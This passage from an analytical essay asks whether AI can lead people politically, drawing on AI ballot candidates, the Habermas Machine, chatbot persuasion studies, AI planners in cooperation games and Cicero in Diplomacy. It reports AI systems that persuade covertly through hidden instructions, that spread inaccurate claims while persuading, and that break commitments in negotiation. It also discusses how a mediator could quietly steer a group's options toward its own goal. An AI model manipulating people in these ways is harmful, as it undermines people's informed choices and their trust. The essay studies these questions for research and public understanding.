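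Miller tried again in 2026, this time for the US Senate, and filed under the single name "Victor". According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026), the office asked him to resubmit the form and clarify that he was a qualified elector and not an AI bot, but he never submitted a valid form. Miller sued. Winger (2026) notes in *Wyoming Republican U.S. Senate Candidate Files Federal Lawsuit* that state law lets candidates use the name people know them by, and Miller said his was Victor. He also complained that no other candidate had needed to confirm being a person (McFarland, 2026, *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*). On 29 May the court denied him an emergency order because it found that his lawsuit was unlikely to succeed. In October a federal judge dismissed his attempt to get on the ballot (Beck, 2026, *Judge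 denies Wyoming AI candidate*).

The dispute was mostly about names and forms. Miller's nephew Landon also promised to let VIC make his decisions, registered under his full name, and got onto the candidate list for Cheyenne's city council. Wyoming's rules therefore kept VIC's name off the ballot without stopping a human candidate from promising to obey it. In Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026), Miller called the meat avatar system "bulletproof". His confidence was reasonable for candidates who fill in the form properly, since politicians may generally take advice from anyone or anything they like.

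### What the stand-in does to the claim that an AI leads

*The AI president* (Al Lily, 2024) sorts possible AI leaders by their level of responsibility, the voting system and how binding the AI's decisions are. The resulting types include the AI President, the AI Dictator, the AI Minister and the AI Consultant. The table applies these three criteria to the five candidates, which takes some judgement because the campaigns were often vague about what they promised.

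| Candidate | Responsibility sought | Who would vote, and on what | How binding the AI's decisions would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tama, 2018 | Running a city | Residents elect the mayor | Unclear; Matsuda would hold the office |
| Leader Lars, 2022 | Leading a party and supplying its programme | Danes elect members of parliament | Not binding on anyone elected |
| AI Steve, 2024 | One seat in Parliament | Constituents elect Endacott, then users vote on policies | By Endacott's promise |
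| VIC, 2024 | A mayor's powers, including a council vote | Residents elect Miller, with no later vote on decisions | By Miller's promise |
| Gaitana IA, 2026 | Two seats in Congress | Voters elect two people, then members vote on bills | By promise, though the founders' accounts differ |

VIC comes closest to a city-scale AI President because the chatbot would have made the decisions itself. AI Steve and Gaitana would mainly have passed on what their users wanted. Legally, though, all five were AI Consultants, because a human stand-in who won could have ignored the system.

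Still, an AI system could in principle lead through a stand-in, as a state acts through its officials. Whether it does depends on how the stand-in acts when he disagrees with it. If he votes as VIC recommends against his own judgement, he is following VIC. If he complies only when he already agrees, he is taking advice, and if he rewords the question until he likes the answer, he is using the system to justify his own choice.

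Miller had much more control over VIC than a civil servant has over a prime minister. He built it and replaced it mid-campaign. A civil servant who could do that to a prime minister would be more powerful than the prime minister. Miller also chose to run, and he conceded to Denver7 that the AI had not made that decision itself.

A voting record could settle the matter if it showed a stand-in regularly obeying the system against his known preferences, but none of these candidates won. Miller's record might have been hard to interpret anyway, because Thier noticed that VIC's ideals resembled Miller's. Miller described VIC's politics as "pretty pragmatic and centrist" and perhaps a little left-leaning, like other OpenAI models. If he was right, some of the city's objectives would have come from OpenAI's training choices, which neither Miller nor the voters of Cheyenne had made.

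Because Miller was standing in for VIC, it is also unclear whom a victory would have legitimised. He told Denver7 that people would be "voting for VIC", but told WRTV "You're voting for me." If elected, Miller would have had a mayor's ordinary legal authority, and VIC would have had at most delegated legitimacy, for as long as Miller kept his promise.

Better technology would not solve this, because a more competent VIC would have had no more control over Miller, except perhaps by being more persuasive. Straight Arrow News quotes a Princeton professor who compared Miller's plan to "replacing a car with a cardboard cutout of a car". As a judgement on competence, the comparison is out of date, since current models can handle 422 pages of council papers with little trouble.

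### Why the candidates lost

One explanation for the poor results is that voters do not want an AI to govern them. Gray told Thier that the "AI bot message did not resonate with voters", and Acosta reads Gaitana's total as a sign that many people remain sceptical. The other is that these candidates would have lost anyway, because most were unknown, none had a major party behind them and some were not mainly trying to win. Staunæs ran the Synthetic Party as part of his doctoral research, and in 2025 he exhibited it with other AI parties, including Matsuda's, at an art gallery in Aarhus. Gaitana's co-founder called it a tool, and Redondo admitted that it ran on three small servers.

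The second explanation for their losses is more plausible. In Cheyenne, the incumbent mayor, Patrick Collins, took 57% of the vote, which left little for any challenger. Y95 Country's *Cheyenne Man Blocked From Running as AI U.S. Senate Candidate* reports that Miller finished fourth of six, so two candidates who had not promised to let a chatbot do the job did worse. Miller told Thier that he had only a few friends and family in the electorate and that most of his 327 voters did not know him.

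The first explanation may still be true. The AI brought these campaigns international press coverage that an unknown local candidate would not normally get. Without it they might have received even fewer votes, so the results may understate hostility to AI rule. Some of their supporters may also have been protesting against the human candidates without believing that a machine had any right to govern. Miller campaigned on contempt for politicians ("we all hate them", he said in 2026), and Redondo described Gaitana as an anti-establishment project.

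Researchers can use surveys to ask more directly about replacing politicians with AI, but respondents don't commit to living under the result. In a better electoral test, a candidate from an established party would run in a seat the party usually wins and promise to vote as an AI system decided. The party's usual share of the vote would then be a baseline for measuring how much support the promise lost.

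## AI mediators and persuaders

Gaitana IA won no seats, so nobody found out how well its software would have combined its members' opinions. Experiments provide better evidence. Some test whether an AI system can mediate by finding a position that a divided group can accept, and others test whether a chatbot can change somebody's mind. Both abilities are relevant to the first function of political leadership, setting objectives, but a system can find out what people want, or change what they want, without choosing the goal itself.

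### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

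1. Every participant privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, the reasons for it.
2. A language model turns these paragraphs into a number of candidate "group statements".
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election, giving each person equal weight.
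5. Participants see the leading statements and rank them for real. The winner goes back to the group.
6. Participants write private critiques of the winner, and the system uses them to produce revised statements. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

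The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group mediated, with some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, although participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

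The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. In the first of three sets of groups, the proportion of groups in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer to agreement, so the mediated statements seem to have caused the increase.

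The convergence may not have depended much on an AI writing the statements. Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, and suggested that private mediation itself could be the cause. Participants also said that their view had not changed in 60% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30%.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the average divided group, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements. Their weight rose to 36% after the critiques, presumably because the people who disliked the initial statement had the most to say about it.

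### Newer mediators and their critics

Groups of five are small enough for a human mediator to handle. Tessler and colleagues (2026) propose seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements it wrote at every level. The proposal still needs testing, and the researchers warn that a system rewarded for broad endorsement might produce bland statements when it has to please so many people.

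*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, human attention. However fast the mediator works, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Habermolt therefore gives people AI representatives that deliberate for them. This could save a lot of time, but it would also involve more guesswork, because a representative has to estimate what somebody would say about a proposal they have never seen. The Habermas Machine makes such guesses as well, but the participants then rank the statements themselves.

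Critics object to the aim of these systems more than to their accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections from 2025. Volpe points out that Habermas did not want deliberation structured to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that a system's target, training data and method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

The second objection seems right, and an older system illustrates it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) built a chat assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages in heated political conversations. It improved the conversations and made participants more willing to let opponents express their views, but it did not change anyone's policy positions. As with the Habermas Machine, its human makers chose its goal before any discussion started. They wanted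 the chat assistant to produce better arguments, whereas the Habermas Machine was meant to produce statements that a group would endorse.

### How much chatbots change opinions

A persuader starts with a conclusion and tries to convince people of it. In the largest set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. The chats lasted nine minutes on average.

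The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by nearly 12. A month after participants chatted with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point. Training a model to persuade could do more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

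Instructions also affected how persuasive a model was. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. But the extra facts were often wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

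Lying does not seem to make these models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared newer models with skilled persuaders, including professional canvassers and four world champion debaters. The AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. But when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters, and the number of checkable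 claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

In the longest follow-up so far, by the same researchers, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after around ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A leader who depended on a single conversation with each follower would therefore lose most of the gains within a year.

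Opinions about well-known candidates may be harder to shift than opinions about policies. David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested chatbots on more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, but the two figures measure different things, since a voter can move four points towards Harris and still vote for Trump.

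### Getting people to act

Political leaders need people to act as well as to agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To count as signing, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

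The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Politicians call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Tucker counted mobilising support as part of leadership, so gaining signatures comes closer to leadership than changing answers on a rating scale does.

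They don't show that an AI can coordinate people, though. Each participant decided alone and gave up little by signing, whether or not anybody else signed. The tenants with the legal claim had a harder problem, because each of them depended on the others.

### Whether people will have the conversation

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot, which they may never do in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It did so for eight weeks, but only in passing and when the topic fitted the conversation. Other users had a normal chatbot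 throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the proposal, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and stealth persuasion by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

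One reason is that UBI rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40% of users in the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned it. But this cannot explain most of the gap. If the whole effect fell on the 60% who did see a mention, it would be 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations per person. That is still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so a passing remark evidently persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

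Another part of the study suggests that a chatbot has more chances to influence its users when its owner can choose the topic than when the users do. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

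Election campaigns have also struggled to get people to engage with AI persuaders. In April 2026 a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor used an AI assistant to text undecided voters before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, which Taylor won easily. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that 1.1 million people received messages and just over 10,000, or about 1%, replied. Nobody has published a measurement of how many votes this changed. If one in five of those who replied had switched sides, which would be a remarkable success, the total would be about 2,000. Some people may also have changed their minds after reading a message without replying.

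### Whose objective it is

In all the persuasion experiments, people decided what the AI should argue for. During the same eight weeks, the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built argued for UBI with people who opposed it and against UBI with people who supported it. A system pursuing its own economic policy goal would be unlikely to do both.

Campaigns keep similar control over their AI texting systems by loading them with approved material and instructing them how to engage voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). One user is Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". The systems also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. A candidate can therefore use one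 system both to learn what voters want and to try to change it, while still deciding the system's goal.

For this reason, persuasive AI may give more power to existing leaders than to any machine. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could go to whoever can best afford the most capable systems. If everyone has access to those systems, power could instead go to the companies that build them, since these companies can decide which positions their systems will argue for.

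To set an objective of its own, an AI would need one that came from somewhere other than its instructions or its followers' requests. One way to check is to change the instructions, or give the system to a different operator, and see whether it keeps pushing for the same thing. The AI would also have to pursue the objective, for instance by trying another argument when the first one failed. A bias does not require such pursuit. The slight lean to the left that Miller saw in VIC, for example, could have existed without any attempt to get a result. People would also have to take up the objective and act on it, since otherwise the system would have no followers.

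None of the persuasion experiments meets the first condition, so they cannot show an AI setting goals for a group. They do show that an AI with such a goal could promote it effectively, whether to the public or to one powerful ally.

Mediators are a less clear case. Keohane's definition of leadership includes clarifying a group's goals, which the Habermas Machine does. Tessler and colleagues (2026) mention that an AI mediator could also propose concrete plans that no participant had raised. If a group adopted one, the AI would have prescribed a policy, to use Tucker's term, although people would still have chosen the topic of discussion. The researchers say that any such proposal should remain open to criticism and rejection.

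### Choosing the options

Some would say that this understates what a mediator already does, because choosing among possible summaries sets the agenda. Suppose that five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age from 18 to 16, and that they would rank three possible statements like this:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower it for all elections | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
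| 2 | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it for all elections |
| 1 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it for all elections | Keep it at 18 |

If the language model writes only two statements, one for lowering the age in all elections and one for keeping it at 18, the first wins three to two. If the model also writes the statement about local elections, that one beats each of the others three to two. The Schulze method, a counting rule that suits the Habermas Machine, always picks a statement that wins all its head-to-head contests, so the group would endorse a different policy even though nobody's opinion had changed.

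The counting rule also affects the result. If only first choices counted, the statement about local elections would come last. But the designers choose the rule, and anyone can examine it, whereas the language model writes a new list every time. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original system had no mechanism to make the list representative and only prevented exact duplicates.

Participants can partly correct a poor list. Any of the five could ask about local elections in their critique, and the revised statements might then include the idea. But one of them would have to think of it first, and people who have just read two fluent statements may not notice that a third is missing.

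The 2024 experiments provide some reassurance that the machine seldom wrote group statements more extreme than the members' own opinions. The researchers scored each text by how far it agreed or disagreed with the question, and 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' opinions. This measure would not detect the problem in the example, because all three statements about the voting age fall within that range.

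Tessler and colleagues also checked whether slant in the machine's statements had shifted opinion across a whole population. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population, separate groups often moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no link between the slant of the statements and the changes in opinion, though a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

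The agenda-setting argument is right that a mediator has influence, but a mediator can influence a group's options without having an objective of its own. A clerk who drafts motions for a committee has the same kind of influence, and we do not normally call the clerk its leader. We might if the clerk drafted the motions to get a particular result. An AI mediator that did the same would be setting the group's goals, and the members might find it very hard to tell, because most of them would still like each statement it drafted.

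### Agreement without a right to rule

Very little of this depended on legitimacy. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had written the group statements, and participants still endorsed them. In the persuasion experiments, people changed their minds because of what the chatbot said, so at most they treated it as a theoretical authority. An AI system can therefore influence what people want without legitimacy of its own, if somebody provides an audience that stays for the conversation.

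But the experiments never asked anybody to accept a loss. When a group's statement favoured one side, people on the other side paid no tax and lost no benefit because of it. A government that used the Habermas Machine to settle asylum policy would have to deal with people who cared a great deal about the outcome, some of whom might misstate their opinions to influence it. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the stakes were real, and whether they would still trust the machine after a political fight.

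## AI planners and negotiators in games with people

Researchers have used games with people to test whether AI systems can perform the second function of political leadership, coordinating followers. They have let AI systems run economic games in which players choose between keeping real money and giving it up for a common purpose. These games required more of people than the experiments with mediators and persuaders did. Researchers have also entered an AI system in a negotiation game where it had no official power over the other players.

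### A redistribution rule that players voted for

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) gave an AI control of a public fund. In each round of their game, four players receive coins. One player always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Each player privately decides how many coins to contribute to the fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a referee divides it among the players.

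The researchers began with three rules that a referee might follow:

- Equal sharing gives everyone a quarter of the fund. A player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of it back, the same rate of return as for the tenants with the leaking roof, and contributions fell from round to round.
- A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. This removes the temptation to free-ride but does nothing about the unequal start.
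- A liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players contribute. Somebody who gives 4 coins out of 4 gets as much as somebody who gives 10 out of 10.

Suppose the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The rich player contributes 5, and two of the poorer players each contribute all 4 of theirs. The table shows what the remaining player has at the end of the round, including any coins kept.

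| Coins contributed | Total under equal sharing | Total under the liberal egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

In the bottom row, the fund receives 17 coins and grows to 27.2. Under equal sharing, the player gets a quarter of that, or 6.8. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the three poorer players each count as 1 because they gave everything, and the rich player counts as 0.5. The player is one of the three poorer players and therefore gets 27.2 ÷ 3.5, or about 7.8. A selfish player would contribute nothing under equal sharing and everything under the liberal egalitarian rule.

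The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. A player who gave 1 of their 4 coins would have finished with little more than the 3 they kept, instead of 5, so players had little reason to make a token contribution.

A popular rule has to reward the poorer players while still giving the rich player, who is harder to motivate, a reason to contribute. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, if the three poorer players contribute everything, the rich player ends up with 10 coins by contributing nothing and 8.8 by contributing all 10. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

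Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate earlier human players. The AI, a separate network, then found its rule by trial and error, adjusting it to win more votes from these simulated players. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again for extra money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the vote against equal sharing, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal groups, where the poorer players started with 2 coins.

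The researchers also trained a version on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this version paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, who formed a majority. The rich players soon stopped contributing coins, which was the main form of resistance the game allowed. This left even the poorer players worse off, and 57.2% of voters preferred the original AI.

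Human referees also did worse than the AI. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Of the 244 people who played under both kinds of referee, 63.3% voted for the AI. The human referees were too slow to reward poorer players for generous contributions. They were amateurs, like the human mediators whom the Habermas Machine beat, but they had the same goal as the AI and a financial reason to pursue it.

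The votes are weaker evidence that people accept an AI's right to redistribute their money. Players saw the referees only as "A" and "B", and the best predictor of a vote was how much the voter had received relative to their starting coins. They were choosing the referee that had treated them well. Koster and colleagues deny that their results support "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep control of implementing policies.

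### Recommending whom to connect with

A planner may also be able to increase cooperation without controlling any money. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) linked 16 players in a network for 15 rounds. Each round, a player either cooperated, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each one 0.10, or defected, paying nothing. This is another collective action problem, since a player with six neighbours paid 0.30 to give them a total of 0.60, and would have been 0.30 better off that round by defecting.

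The AI could only recommend that two players make or break a link, and the players could refuse. The researchers compared it with three other planners in 48 groups. Cooperation averaged 69.5% at the start.

| Planner | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| Never recommends a change | 42.8% |
| Recommends changes at random | 57.0% |
| Separates defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| AI | 77.7% |

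Cooperation rose only under the AI, which treated defectors with unexpected leniency. It kept them in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, and recommended more links between defectors and cooperators early in the game than late. Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so the players had not simply learned that cooperating earned them more. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform contributed.

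The AI changed whose behaviour each player saw and depended on, and many players responded by cooperating. This differs from both kinds of influence in the tenants' example, which were announcing a plan and fining people.

In 14 new groups, a much simpler planner raised cooperation about as much as the AI had. The researchers wrote it after studying the AI's recommendations, and it used only the round number and the players' last choices. For example, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last. Cooperation fell under a planner that matched the AI's number of links but ignored how people behaved, and it fell steeply under one that linked as many people as possible.

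An AI may therefore be useful for discovering a way to coordinate people but unnecessary for carrying it out. The discovery may not require deep learning either. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had already used simpler bots, which intervened in players' choice of partners using only local information. Cooperation in their experiment rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

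### Managing a common pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave an AI control over everything that players received. Four people share a pool of 200 units, which the instructions describe as a field of flowers with a "manager". In each round, the manager offers each player part of the pool. The player keeps some of the offer as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool can never exceed 200, and it cannot recover if it falls to zero.

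The group can go on indefinitely if everyone keeps no more than 29% of each offer. A player who receives 50 units, for example, can keep about 14, because the other 36 grow back to 50. But anyone who keeps more earns more, at least for a while, and leaves less for the whole group.

The two obvious ways of managing the pool, equal and proportional offers, did badly over 40 rounds. When the manager made equal offers, people could take more than their share without losing their next offer, and the pool usually collapsed. When offers were proportional to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing in one round was offered nothing from then on. The pool survived in 60% of these games, but never with all four players still taking part.

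The AI, trained to maximise the players' total earnings, produced about 150% more than the proportional rule, with less inequality. When players returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It was stricter when the pool was low and more equal when it was full. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row under a retrained AI. Their earnings rose from the first game to the last, so they had evidently not learned to exploit it.

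The researchers again copied the AI's approach in a simple rule. For a pool of R units, the manager divides a fraction (R ÷ 200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. Because the exponent is high, the equally shared fraction is large only when the pool is nearly full. It is 100% at 200 units, about 32% at 190, and only about 0.2% at 150. This rule did roughly as well as the original AI.

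The retrained AI then earned players more than the simple rule did, but they still preferred the simple rule. They judged it fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play with it again. This counts against the idea that people will accept an AI leader if it gets good results. The reason for their preference is unclear, because the simple rule also left players more equal, and the researchers explained how it worked but said of the AI only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. If players preferred the rule because it was better explained, an AI leader might win people over by giving better reasons, but if they preferred it because it left them more equal, the AI would have needed a different goal.

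More recent work has extended the planner to larger networks, but with simulated players instead of people. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains an AI to divide resources among overlapping local pools, then reduces what it learned to simpler rules. The players change strategy according to a mathematical formula, so the results provide little evidence about whether people would go along with such a planner.

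### How Cicero coordinated other players

In the board game Diplomacy, an AI has to coordinate people as one of seven players, without the special position of a referee or manager. Each player commands armies and fleets in Europe on the eve of the First World War and tries to capture a majority of 34 supply centres. Evenly matched units block each other, so a player usually needs another player's support to advance. The players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at the same time. Promises are not binding, and betrayal is common.

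Meta, the company that owns Facebook, built an AI called Cicero for this game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it connected a planning program to a language model:

1. The planner predicts what the other players will do, using the board, their conversations with Cicero and records of how people usually play.
2. It chooses the orders that would serve Cicero best if those predictions were right.
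3. For each player Cicero talks to, it selects a move that the player might plausibly agree to and that would help Cicero.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of moves. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, for example, the message might ask Italy for support there.
5. Filters remove many of the messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

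Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message. It could pull its fleet back if England agreed to end a fight, but kept its defences in place if England replied with hostility. Its messages were mostly honest about its plans at the time, but it could change those plans later.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Seven equally good players would average about 14% each. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament.

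There is evidence that Cicero could change people's minds. In a test game against one of its developers, Cicero played France and asked for Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero told Turkey that it could take Serbia and Rome, explained the moves, and got Turkey to agree. This is fairly pure coordination, because Cicero could not order Turkey to do anything and had to offer a plan that would benefit both.

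But Cicero planned its messages only around the current turn. It had no model of how a conversation might affect a relationship later in the game, whereas a political leader usually depends on the same followers repeatedly. Its objective was also fixed, since the rules of Diplomacy define winning. It chose intermediate goals for itself and its allies, such as an attack on Austria, but only as means of winning.

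People can also learn from a system like this without following its orders. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a related AI called Diplodocus, which played a version of the game without messages. Zijlstra recalls that it repeatedly used strategies that experienced players usually avoid. After some hesitation, Zijlstra let some of its ideas influence how he played, a small example of the theoretical authority that a good adviser has.

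### Players who knew about the AI

Cicero's opponents in 2022 did not know it was an AI. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell players that an AI was in their game until the research was over. No message during the games indicated that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

The researchers hid that Cicero was an AI because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and because they expected players who knew to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had said they tried to identify the AI to attack it. A leader that people attack once they recognise it has a serious problem, however good its plans are. The 2022 league therefore shows that people will follow an AI's suggestions when they think it is a person, but it doesn't show what they would do if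 they knew it was an AI.

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing every other country. The human players knew an AI was in the game but had to work out which countries it controlled, and they became fairly good at this by the end.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if every place had had an equal chance. It was clearly a strong player, but its strength seems to have come mainly from tactics, because when copies of Cicero played each other, giving some of them the ability to talk made little difference to their results.

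Cicero was much less successful than human players at getting people to do what it suggested. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see when somebody dropped a plan and adopted another player's suggestion. Players did this after 21.1% of other people's attempts to persuade them and 10.9% of Cicero's.

Players also trusted Cicero less than its behaviour seems to have deserved. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. But Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other, according to the researchers' software, which made many mistakes, so this comparison is rough. Players marked roughly 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies (273 of about 5,150), compared with 2% of their messages to each other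 (45 of about 2,280). The researchers suggest that people felt free to lie to Cicero because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

The players' knowledge that they faced an AI may not explain all of this. Uncertainty about the leader made coordination harder in Wilson and Rhodes's experiments, and it may do the same among Diplomacy players who suspect that an ally is a machine. But Cicero's messages may also have been less convincing in themselves. It sometimes contradicted its own plans, which might make a sensible player distrust any ally, human or AI. The 2022 and 2024 games also differed in the number of humans and the time allowed for negotiation, among other things, so we cannot measure the effect of disclosure by comparing them. A better experiment would use the same AI throughout and tell a random half of the groups that it was an AI.

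### Diplomacy with newer models

Cicero needed a language model trained on more than 40,000 human games and a planner built for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduces software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiations, without special training. Larger models did best. Such tests are better evidence of how AI agents deal with each other than of how human followers would respond to them.

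Whoever instructs these models partly determines how they negotiate. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites research in which changing the instructions was enough to turn a model from a cooperative negotiator into an adversarial one. As with the persuasive chatbots, the person giving the instructions can therefore decide whether the system tries to build an alliance or exploit one.

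Cicero's poor record at persuasion no longer shows what AI can do. Its language model was tiny by current standards, and by 2026 AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Its human opponents' distrust may be harder to overcome, because more fluent messages don't give people a reason to think that a player they know is an AI is on their side, and may even make some people more suspicious.

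### Why people went along

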